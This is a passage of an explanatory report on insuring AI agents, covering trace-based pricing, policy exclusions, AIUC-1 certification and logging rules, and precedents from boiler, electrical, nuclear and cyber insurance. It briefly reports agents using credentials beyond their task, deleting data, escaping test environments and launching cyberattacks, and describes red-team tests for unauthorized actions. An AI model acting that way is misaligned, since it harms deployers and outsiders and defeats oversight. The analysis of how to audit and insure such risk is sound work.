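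Exposure is the only part of this formula that depends directly on data from the agent's operation, and a usage meter can supply that data. An insurer could therefore use the formula to set a price without reading any traces. If pricing were its only concern, it would ask for outside tests and usage figures before detailed logs. The logs matter more when a customer makes a claim.

### From audits to data from model providers

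Prices based on tests soon go out of date, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to keep checking after issuing a policy. They expect two stages. In the first, auditors would examine a firm's safeguards, working practices and legal policies against a standard, repeat the technical tests perhaps every quarter, and redo the full audit every year. Each audit would have two rounds, with time between them to fix problems. A firm that failed to fix them could face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal.

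Trout and colleagues intend this stage to be labour-intensive because the work would teach insurers which controls reduce losses. The stage would suit a bank better than a firm like the one above, which has about $3,100 a year to spend on proving itself.

Later, cloud companies and model providers would send data to the insurer. They could report which model version a deployer uses, which tools its agents call and in what order, how often filters block a request, and whether human approval steps work as designed. This would cost each deployer less and give the insurer a record that the deployer does not control. A deployer might satisfy its insurer by agreeing to share this data, even if it doesn't keep a good log of its own.

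The plan has some weaknesses. A model provider sees requests to its model but may not see what happens next at a bank or in a database. It would also supply evidence about losses for which it might be responsible. A firm that runs a downloadable model on its own servers has no model provider to report on it. Trout and colleagues expect audits to continue for high-risk and unusual uses, which would cover some of these cases.

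Sharing the results among insurers could also backfire. Trout and colleagues want the industry to pool its incident data. In Jin and Vasserman's model of car insurance, an insurer forced to publish its monitoring data would monitor fewer drivers, because competitors could use the data it had paid to collect. Incident reports differ from monitoring data, but an insurer might hesitate for the same reason.

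### Pricing each task from its trace

Xu and colleagues would base the price on traces. The unit they insure, which they call an episode, combines a customer, a task and a trace with the value of the task, the assets at risk, the cost of a review and the expected claim. The customer matters because the same action can be harmless in one firm and ruinous in another. In their simulation, average assets at risk range from $2,000, for a customer whose agents mostly look things up, to $250,000, for one whose agents handle financial operations.

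The method applies only to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable traces. Xu and colleagues argue that insurers could not cover an unrestricted general-purpose agent this way, because they would have nothing suitable to compare it with.

Software sorts the actions in a trace into classes such as reading, writing and deleting, then scores each action on five dimensions:

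- Irreversibility runs from 0 for reading a file, through 0.8 for sending an email, to 1 for a permanent deletion.
- Blast radius is the number of files, services, records or outside parties the action could affect.
- Uncertainty is how unsure the agent is, which repeated runs can reveal if they produce different actions.
- Timing is the action's position in the task, since an early mistake can affect everything after it.
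- Attribution is how clearly the evidence would tie a loss to the action.

The action's score is its irreversibility multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four, so reading a file scores zero whatever else is true of it. The score for the whole trace is 60 per cent the average action and 40 per cent the average of the worst fifth, which prevents many harmless actions from hiding a dangerous one. A standard curve turns this into a probability of failure. The software then works out the expected claim from that probability, the customer's assets and the policy's terms. The premium is:

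Premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × average of the worst 5 per cent of claims

Here θ is a small general loading, set at 5 per cent, and λ determines how much the insurer charges for extreme losses.

In one worked example, an agent corrects how a program reads dates, then runs a bulk change on a live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the program edit scores 0.081 and the database change scores 0.621. With λ at 0.3 and $50 for administration, the method gives a 22 per cent chance of failure, an expected loss of $6,453 and a premium of $12,324. The calculation uses only the worst action, but the general rule uses the worst fifth, which here means two actions. Averaging those two would lower the chance of failure to 13 per cent and the expected loss by about 40 per cent.

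An insurer cannot base a premium on a trace that does not exist yet. Xu and colleagues would therefore set prices from completed traces, and use the trace of a run still in progress to decide whether to stop that run for review. The deployer would have to keep its traces and give the insurer access to them, which is much more than Trout and colleagues' formula requires.

### What the simulated losses establish

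The fall in average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 comes from 25,000 simulated episodes. When all customers paid the same price, those with little at risk overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and then left, as the careful firm does in the two-firm example.

However, the simulation makes the traces unusually informative. It draws a hidden probability of failure for each episode, generates the action scores as noisy versions of that probability, and sets the correct price at that probability times an average loss. In a related test of the simulation, the estimated and hidden probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.948, where 1 means identical order. Real traces were far less informative. On 5,000 runs by coding agents, the method scored 0.637 at separating failed tasks from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many failed tasks also would not lead to an insurance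 claim.

The expert check is also weaker than it sounds. The reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but the sheet already contained suggested answers, which makes agreement easier. The reviewer fully endorsed the reasoning about losses in 53.7 per cent of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the check supports the labels but not the size of the losses.

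The 72 per cent cut in tail losses, the average of the worst 5 per cent, comes from 1,000 real coding traces. Intervening whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost affected 18.8 per cent of episodes and reduced tail losses to about $3,100. Intervening whenever a dangerous type of tool appeared affected 25.7 per cent of episodes and left tail losses of about $5,000. The traces record real actions, but the dollar losses are hypothetical. Rules assign a loss to each trace and assume how much of it a review would prevent, so the 72 per cent partly results from those assumptions.

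Nobody can yet check these results against real claims, but the underlying mathematics is more certain. Xu and colleagues prove that traces and customer data improve prices only if customers with the same product have different expected losses, and that the improvement grows with the difference. In the two-firm example, the single price is wrong by $40,000 for each firm, and good records remove the whole error. If both firms had expected losses of $60,000, records would not improve the price.

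### When perfect records are not enough

Rothschild and Stiglitz limited their model to risks that an insurer can spread over many customers. They gave nuclear war, floods and plagues as examples of risks that an insurer cannot spread this way. A faulty update to a widely used AI model could be another, because it could cause losses for many customers at once.

If an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the careful one, each with a 2 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million, and the losses are independent, it can expect about 20 claims annually and will rarely see more than 35. Premiums of $20,000 per firm bring in $20 million, and a moderate reserve covers years with more claims than expected.

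Now suppose that half of each firm's risk comes from a shared model. In one year out of a hundred, a bad update causes all 1,000 firms to lose $1 million each. Each firm's chance of a loss is still 2 per cent and its expected loss is still $20,000, but the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion at once. If investors want 5 per cent a year for keeping the $980 million beyond expected losses available, that adds $49,000 to each premium. The total is $69,000, but each firm will pay no more than $27,500. The insurer therefore cannot sell full cover at any price, even if it knows every probability exactly and has a perfect trace from every agent.

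The risk of a shared failure remains however many customers an insurer adds. Suppose the failure has probability q in a given year, and the average claim is m₁ in a year when it happens and m₀ otherwise. Xu and colleagues show that the variance of the average claim approaches q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)² as the number of customers grows. In the example, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) never falls below about $98,000 per firm, compared with about $4,400 for 1,000 firms that fail independently.

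The likelihood of such an event is unclear. Besides model updates, Trout and colleagues list several possible causes, including failures at the three largest cloud companies, flaws in popular tools, court rulings that expand liability, and agents that set off mistakes in one another. They consider the risk low or manageable for now but expect that to change quickly. Most developers keep a backup from another model provider, and companies have patched known flaws fast. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, shared failures hurt insurers' finances less than premiums set too low to cover extreme losses, at least at the low frequencies they tested.

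Insurers can cap what they pay, buy insurance of their own (reinsurance) or exclude losses from the shared cause. A list of the models each customer uses would show an insurer how many of its policies depend on the same provider, but with three providers dominating the market, it could not spread its policies very widely. If it excluded failures of the shared model, it could cover the rest of the careful firm's risk for about $10,000, before costs and profit. The firm would bear the other half of its expected loss itself, and would need logs to tell which losses came from the shared model.

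## What AI insurance policies exclude and require in 2026

American insurers can now add standard exclusions to their policies that apply to far more than failures of a shared model, with no exception for firms with good records.

### The ISO exclusions

Most American insurers base their general liability policies, the basic cover for businesses against claims by outsiders, on wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). This ISO belongs to the data company Verisk and is not the standards body behind ISO/IEC 24970. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) illustrates the accumulation risk behind them, where one fault causes many losses, with a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire defective batch on a production line.

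Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) printed Verisk's description of the three forms:

| Form | Cover it changes | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
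| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations (claims over goods sold or work finished) | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 40 48, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including code. An agent built on a language model fits that definition, and some insurers have filed their own definitions that name autonomous agents.

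An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI use may apply even when AI did only a small part of the work. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes quotes a researcher at Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, who says the exclusion could apply if a contractor uses AI for one estimate, does everything else by hand, and the estimate contributes to a later claim. Under such a clause, a log proving that an agent did the work would help the insurer refuse to pay.

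These forms would probably have made little difference at PocketOS, because the rental companies lost bookings and working time, which are neither bodily injury nor physical damage. Their claims would fit better under technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers failures in a supplier's product or service.

W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a broader exclusion for errors and omissions, directors' and fiduciary policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. It also extends to the policyholder's own policies and procedures on AI, according to Insurance Journal. A firm with this clause therefore has no cover against a claim that it governed its agents badly,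 and can't restore its cover by improving how it governs them. If PocketOS's errors and omissions policy had contained the clause, PocketOS could not have recovered anything for the rental companies' claims, even with a perfect trace.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

Trades Coverage counted 4,078 generative AI exclusion records in state filings up to 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. They cover the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. Each record is for one state, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states could account for 40 records. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed exclusions and that some have not used them. The Trades Coverage count leaves out non-admitted insurers, which operate outside the ordinary state filing system, so Rosanes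 thinks the exclusions are more widespread than it suggests.

Filing a form only gives an insurer permission to use it. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters apply case by case. AIG filed generative AI exclusions but told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it had "no plans to implement them at this time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. In July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were using them.

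State regulators have rejected few of the AI exclusions that insurers have filed. The data firm Insuraviews analysed filings from January to April 2026 and found that regulators had approved over 41 per cent of the exclusions and rejected less than 1 per cent. The rejections were mostly for vague definitions or overly broad wording. Seven insurers accounted for more than 60 per cent of the filings. About 40 per cent of all the filings were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim exceeds the limit of an ordinary policy.

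Late in 2025 a co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells cover for the excluded losses, predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately. That figure now looks far too high. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) still described most insurers as silent on AI in September 2026, and the market as split, with no clear standard.

### Cyber insurers after the 2026 agent incidents

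In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without direct human instruction. Nobody reported damage. Reuters spoke to eight executives at major companies, as well as analysts, and found that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to a report that Carrier Management carried in August. QBE said its policy still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover.

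The clarification matters because many cyber policies are written on the assumption that a security event has occurred. Reuters describes a company that gives an agent access to its network to fix vulnerabilities. The agent exploits one, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. As at PocketOS, no hacker is involved, and there may have been no unauthorized access at the start.

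Some insurers were also discussing two narrower exclusions. One would exclude losses that a single model or platform causes at many organisations at once. The other would exclude losses from a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. Insurers could hardly apply the second exclusion without the agent's configuration and a record of its actions.

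The insurance broker Marsh has argued against broad AI exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers represent insurance buyers, so Marsh has reason to prefer wide cover. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, which also advises policyholders, describes cyber policies as the most stable source of cover for AI losses. It reports that errors and omissions insurers are becoming stricter and that the broadest exclusions appear in directors' and employment policies.

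Nobody quoted in either Reuters report mentioned a requirement to keep logs. If an insurer confirms that its cyber policy applies whether or not AI was involved, the deployer is covered for an agent's mistakes without having to prove anything new about the agent.

### Policies that cover AI by name

Reuters reports that Armilla, Munich Re's AiSure and AXA XL sell cover for specific AI losses, such as those from false output, intellectual property infringement and models that perform worse than expected. The cyber insurer Coalition has added cover for reputational harm from deepfakes, including the cost of forensic analysis and takedowns.

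Testudo sells through Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Before its launch it planned to cover five kinds of claim against a policyholder, all of them caused by AI outputs:

- financial loss from errors or misstatements
- defamation and infringement of intellectual property
- bodily injury
- property damage
- accidental disclosure of protected data

The rental companies might have had a claim of the first kind, but the list leaves out PocketOS's own losses.

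Testudo's conditions are light. It promised no "invasive, time-consuming audits", and instead offers brokers reports on a client's exposure and monitors AI lawsuits. But it seeks businesses that use other companies' AI systems, and turns away firms that develop generative AI, sell it as a service or customise a model to build a product. Those rules might have let PocketOS qualify but would exclude Cursor.

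The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) focuses on the vendors that Testudo refuses and asks them for far more evidence. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes AIUC's plan to offer a standard, an audit and liability insurance together. The insurance would protect both the vendor and its customers if, for example, a sales agent exposed personal data or a financial assistant misquoted tax rules. Safer agents would have lower premiums.

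Few companies have bought any of this cover. Fenwick describes such products as early-stage and not yet widely adopted, and warns that those covering only named scenarios can narrow a firm's protection. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to sell underwriters evidence about AI risk, as saying that most companies have not bought AI policies. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, predicted a $500 billion market for agent insurance by 2030. That is about eighteen times what Munich Re expects the whole cyber insurance market to be worth that year, so it should probably not be taken seriously as a forecast.

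### How a vendor gets an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. The text released on 15 July 2026 accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Certification involves these steps:

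1. The vendor chooses the agent to certify. The audit firm Schellman expects companies with several agents to start with the riskiest.
2. AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and take part in closing the gaps.
3. An outside auditor that AIUC has accredited checks the evidence. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. BSI, the British standards and certification company, also performs these audits.
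4. AIUC puts the agent through thousands of hostile scenarios, reviews the results and the auditor's evidence, and issues the certificate. Schellman describes its own part as collecting the evidence and reporting on it.
5. AIUC tests the agent again every quarter, and the auditor returns after a year.

By Schellman's estimate, most organisations need four to eight weeks for the assessment. A vendor with a certificate can then seek insurance.

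AIUC gives the example of an agent that pays an unauthorized refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The vendor has to limit the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and keep records of its tool calls. The standard also requires a test, at least every three months, in which a tester tries to get the agent to take unauthorized actions, open restricted data or make decisions outside its job. A similar test of Cursor might have revealed that its agent would use a token it found in an unrelated file.

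It would not have revealed that PocketOS had left such a token unsecured. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular customer has configured the product safely. A deployer therefore can't make its own agents auditable by choosing a certified vendor, although it may get better logs that way.

### The logging control, E015

E015 requires the vendor to keep "logs of AI system processes, actions, and agent outputs where permitted". These logs are meant to help people investigate incidents, audit the system and explain its behaviour. Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a vendor "should" have and others that it "may" have. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, an unofficial copy of an earlier version, marks E015 as mandatory and labels the "should" controls core and the "may" controls supplemental.

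The core controls are fairly basic. The vendor should record inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata, and store them with suitable retention periods and access controls. AIUC does not define a suitable period, so a vendor that keeps logs for 30 days might meet the requirement if its auditor agreed. A customer could easily take longer than that to bring a claim.

Much of what an investigator would want in a dispute is optional. The supplemental controls cover the parameters and results of tool calls, work handed to other agents, human approvals, and protection that reveals altered or missing entries. A vendor can therefore certify an agent whose logs it could edit undetected. The record that distinguishes the approved email from the unapproved one in Zhao's example would also be optional.

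Another requirement, D003, partly makes up for this because its core controls include tracking all tool calls. The standard's text has also become more demanding. The July version of E015 adds a control for the full chain of an agent's actions, though it is optional (a "may").

The proof AIUC accepts may also be weak. Under the earlier version, the vendor supplied evidence once a year, typically a screenshot of the logging code, a configuration file or some sample log entries. A screenshot can show that someone switched logging on, but not that the log is complete. The code review Sensiba describes is a better check if auditors do it thoroughly.

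AIUC recommended more record-keeping for banks than it requires of its own applicants. It advised the Financial Stability Board to encourage records of retrieved content, tool calls with their parameters and results, permissions, human approvals and consequences. It also warned that a model's written reasoning can give false assurance, although its own standard lists reasoning traces among the optional records. Full traces can contain a lot of personal data, and small vendors may struggle to store them safely, so some leniency makes sense. But an insurer that relied on the certificate alone would not know whether it could reconstruct an incident.

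### Whether AIUC can judge its own customers

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser sees a conflict of interest because AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. He compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because they lose money when a certified agent fails.

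The reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays. Goldman reported that the company was working with insurance partners. AIUC has less to lose from certifying carelessly if a partner bears most of the risk on a policy, and it has no policy losses at all when a vendor takes the certificate without buying insurance. Losses may also come years after the fee is paid. Knowing AIUC's share of the losses would be more informative than any statement of principle.

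Zeltser has two other objections, and the insurance business does little to address either. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify, including which tools and data flows. (AIUC did propose a definition to the Financial Stability Board.) The vendor also picks its auditor, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be quick and undemanding. AIUC adds to the problem by helping to close the gaps it later assesses.

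AIUC has disclosed its commercial interest and warned that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence". Zeltser advises buyers to treat the certificate as useful evidence, check which agent and model versions the audit covered, and ask for the latest quarterly results.

### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, is the best example so far of a vendor whose insurance may have depended on keeping records. LRQA, a certification company that works with AIUC, describes ElevenLabs's policy as the world's first for AI voice agents and says that AIUC-1 certification "unlocked" it. If that means the insurer would have refused an uncertified agent, then keeping records under E015 was a condition of coverage, as were the outside audit and the quarterly tests.

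However, LRQA was promoting a partnership, and its announcement doesn't include the policy's wording or limit. "Unlocked" could also mean that the certificate lowered the premium or saved the insurer some work. Even if the insurer did require the certificate, this is one policy for one kind of agent, and the requirement applied to the vendor, not to the businesses that deploy its agents.

### What insurers require, ask about and recommend

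The table sorts the demands by how binding they are and places each on the four levels of requirement.

| Demand | How binding it is | Level |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and Berkley exclusions | No demand, since records do not restore the cover | None |
| AIUC-1: log inputs, steps and outputs | Needed for the certificate | Keep records |
| AIUC-1: set a retention period and restrict access | Needed for the certificate, with no fixed period | Preserve them |
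| AIUC-1: let an auditor review code, configuration and logs | Needed for the certificate | Open them |
| AIUC-1: outside tests at least every three months | Needed for the certificate | Outside testing |
| AIUC-1: full traces and tamper-evident logs | Optional | Keep and preserve records |
| Usage policies, access controls and staff training | Underwriters consider them | None |
| Disclosing, logging and auditing AI outputs | Some insurers have begun to look for this | Keep and open records |

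The requirements in the AIUC-1 rows become conditions of coverage only if an insurer requires the certificate, as ElevenLabs' insurer may have done. The auditor gets access before a loss, but E015 doesn't give an insurer or a customer the right to read the logs afterwards. An insurance policy or a sales contract could add that right.

The last two rows come from Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for financial advisers. In Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, he draws on his experience of the industry and calls the use of AI governance in underwriting "directional rather than formalized at this stage". He expected it to develop over the next one or two years. This is one person's impression, but it fits the rest of the evidence. If most of insurers' exposure to agents is silent, as Trout and colleagues estimate, then most of it carries no condition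 specific to agents.

Fenwick notes that insurers are also changing their application questions, and they could start basing prices on the answers without announcing it. In November 2026 the broker Lockton warned that transactions by autonomous agents could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective (Snape 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

### Competition and the "auditable" exception

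For now, competition discourages strict conditions. According to Big "I"'s account of the 2026 filings, the commercial market is softening and insurers are adding extensions to several kinds of policy. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive AI exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive, and that some competitors may prefer to cover the risk for an extra premium. Testudo already advertises coverage without audits. Underwriters have also seen very few claims so far, so they have little evidence that firms without logs cost more to insure.

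Insuraviews' presenters nevertheless expect insurers to split their AI exclusions in 2026 and 2027 into those that remain absolute and those that restore cover for "disclosed and auditable AI use". Under the second kind, a deployer would have to show that its agents were auditable before the insurer paid, which would make auditability a condition of coverage in ordinary business policies as well as specialist ones. The presenters based this forecast on how cyber exclusions developed, and Big "I" names no insurer that has filed such a clause. The clause's effect would depend on how it defined "auditable", since a firm could meet a loose definition with the basic logs that E015 requires.

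## When insurers made inspection a condition: boilers, electrical goods, nuclear plants and cyber security

Cyber insurance, the precedent on which Insuraviews bases its forecast, is the closest parallel to insurance for AI agents. Three older cases, beginning with a steam boiler insurer founded in 1866, show how insurers came to inspect or test what they covered.

### Steam boilers

In the mid-nineteenth century, a steam boiler exploded in the United States about every four days, according to Carrier Management (2023). The Mississippi steamboat Sultana blew up in 1865 and killed more than 1,800 people, including Union soldiers returning from the Civil War. Many people considered such explosions acts of God.

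Members of the Hartford Polytechnic Club, a group of business and civic leaders in Connecticut, thought that better standards and regular inspections could prevent many boiler explosions. In June 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected its customers' boilers and paid for the damage if one exploded, so a crack its inspectors missed could cost it money. Munich Re, which now owns the company, writes that the founders saw insurance as an incentive to inspect and as a guarantee of the inspection's quality.

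The inspectors found many defects. An early notice, Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, lists 332 boilers examined in one February. By January 1871 the monthly total was 1,030, according to a report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). The inspectors looked inside only 363 of those boilers. They found 431 defects that month and regarded 163 as dangerous, or roughly one for every six boilers examined.

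The company's main way to get owners to accept inspections was to make them a condition of cover, but owners who disliked inspections could go without insurance. Its influence later spread beyond its customers. Munich Re's *If it were just insurance, it wouldn’t be HSB* says that the company's "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers, though this is the company's own account. The defect counts are better evidence that the inspections were useful, but estimating how many explosions they prevented would require accident rates for inspected and uninspected boilers.

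### Electrical goods

Electrical equipment brought new fire hazards in the late nineteenth century, and property insurers paid for many of the fires. In 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote safety standards, tested products and certified those that passed. The law did not require a UL mark, but according to Trout and colleagues, the mark became a practical test of whether a product was insurable, and retailers and wholesale buyers looked for it too. Manufacturers that skipped the test therefore risked losing sales.

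Certification later gained legal force through building and electrical codes. In 1896, fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association, which drafts model codes that state and local governments can adopt. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that they almost always do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set prices accordingly. Some of these codes require products that UL or another approved organisation has certified.

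The arc-fault circuit interrupter, a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, shows how quickly this route can work. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and published a standard in 1996, and the American electrical code required the device in 1999. Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27 per cent, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The device can't account for the whole decline, because other things changed in those 23 years and electrical codes mainly govern new wiring.

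### Nuclear plants

Private insurers initially refused to cover nuclear power plants, and the US government had to press them to do so (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Once they had money at stake, they estimated the risk surprisingly well. They expected about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), while a government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that means one incident every four years rather than one every 200. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude.

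American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the liability cover that plants must carry, employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect plants. Their findings determine an Engineering Rating Factor, which raises or lowers the plant's premium.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 showed plant operators how underinsured they were against damage to their own property. That year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and they backed it with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The institute accredits operators, sends staff from other plants to inspect them, and pools data on incidents. Plants that do well pay lower premiums. The operators had little choice but to take part, because the mutual belonged to their whole industry and another accident would have harmed them all.

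Serious incidents such as partial core melts then declined sharply, and nuclear insurers began keeping more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. Trout and colleagues count this as a success for insurance, but insurance was probably only part of the cause, since federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident. Trout notes that the threat of government intervention can make private regulation work better.

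### Cyber insurance before the ransomware losses

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal information, and cyber insurance grew out of covering the lawsuits that followed. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in October 2012 to discuss expanding cyber insurance. Officials expected insurers to learn from claims which safeguards worked, and then to require them or offer discounts for them, much as fire insurers had done with sprinklers.

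Some early cyber policies did contain strict conditions. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* compared three products from the early 2000s, all of which excluded losses if the customer had failed to take reasonable steps to maintain and upgrade its security. Insurers also refused to pay firms that had not backed up their files. PocketOS, whose newest accessible backup was three months old, might have struggled to claim under such a policy.

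By about 2019, terms like these had become rare. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, interviewed nine underwriters at Lloyd's and reviewed several other studies. One of these studies examined 44 application forms and found that insurers collected only basic information about an applicant's technology. It also found that 45 per cent of the pricing methods insurers had filed with US regulators did not account for security. Large clients often skipped the form and answered questions by phone, and some questions went unanswered.

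Discounts for good security were small. One underwriter told Woods and Moore that "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs". Most security measures cost far more than they saved on the premium, so a discount could persuade only a firm that had almost decided to buy them anyway.

Brokers were a large part of the reason. They steered applicants to the insurers with the easiest application process, so an underwriter who asked hard questions lost business. A broker's commission is usually a percentage of the premium, so brokers have more reason to negotiate for wider cover than for a cheaper policy with more obligations. Several underwriters hoped that insurance would become scarcer so that they could demand more from clients. Competition law would probably have prevented them from agreeing among themselves to demand more.

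The main exception was a dispute between Columbia Casualty and Cottage Health System, a hospital operator. The insurer refused to pay for a breach because Cottage had used factory default settings and software too old to receive security updates, although its application had said otherwise. It was the first case of its kind, and many observers concluded only that Cottage should have negotiated to remove the policy terms behind the refusal.

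Insurers also had a limited interest in prevention. Cyber insurance covers only 28 per cent of an insured business's losses in an average breach, according to Trout and colleagues. If a $100,000 safeguard prevents $200,000 of expected losses, it is a good investment for the customer. But the insurer saves only $56,000, so it would lose money if it paid for the safeguard.

Large attacks did not immediately change this. In 2017 the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, but American cyber insurers still paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums that year. In a 2017 survey of 395 insurance professionals, 15 per cent said WannaCry and similar events had a moderate or significant effect on underwriting, and 45 per cent said they had none.

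### Ransomware and multi-factor authentication

Claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose so fast in 2020 and 2021 that insurers raised their premiums abruptly. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that ransomware ended two decades in which applicants and brokers sought out underwriters with low standards and low prices. Insurers who could judge security finally had a chance to use their knowledge.

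Many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication (MFA), which makes users prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone, so that an intruder can't log in with a stolen password alone. MFA was not new, and Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread it much earlier, and so reduced the ransomware losses, if reinsurers and supervisors had pressed them to set minimum requirements.

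In his own paper, Trout puts more weight on the pandemic. Staff began working from home before employers could secure the new arrangements, and criminals exploited people's anxiety and reliance on official advice. The two explanations are compatible, since the pandemic helps explain the timing of the attacks and the soft market helps explain why so many insured firms were easy targets.

Cyber insurers changed quickly by the standards of insurance. They had sold cover for about twenty years without demanding much, but within about two years of the first heavy losses, some were refusing customers who lacked one particular security control.

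### The Travelers lawsuit

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, bought a cyber policy from Travelers in April 2022. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) was a condition of cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). The application asked whether ICS required MFA for "administrative or privileged access", and ICS answered yes. Travelers also had the chief executive sign a separate form about MFA, according to JD Supra (2022), citing the insurer's complaint.

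In May, attackers broke into ICS's servers and installed ransomware. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, Travelers investigated and found that ICS had used MFA to protect only its firewall, not its servers or other systems. On 6 July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which would treat it as though it had never existed. Travelers said that it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth.

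The case never reached trial. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that on 26 August the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the start, and agreed that nobody could claim under it for any past, present or future loss. ICS therefore lost its cover for the attack about seven weeks after the lawsuit began.

Because ICS agreed to this, the court did not have to decide what a "yes" on the form meant. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, an article from another law firm, suggested that Travelers might have had difficulty proving its case. A company with MFA on its firewall could perhaps have given that answer in good faith. A question about whether a company "logs the actions of its AI agents" would invite the same kind of dispute, because a firm might log tool calls but not their arguments, or log one agent and forget another.

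The lawsuit also shows the weakness of a condition that the insurer checks only after a loss. Travelers could refuse to pay, and other policyholders presumably took note, but nobody found the unprotected servers in time to stop the attack. Hartford Steam Boiler, by contrast, inspected boilers before any explosion.

The payment card industry had a similar problem. Its security council can fine merchants that break its rules or stop them from accepting cards, which is a stronger threat than any insurer has. Yet after nearly every large card theft, investigators found that the merchant had broken the rules. Woods and Moore think this weakened the incentive to comply, because firms came to expect to be found in violation whatever they did.

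### Whether the required controls reduced losses

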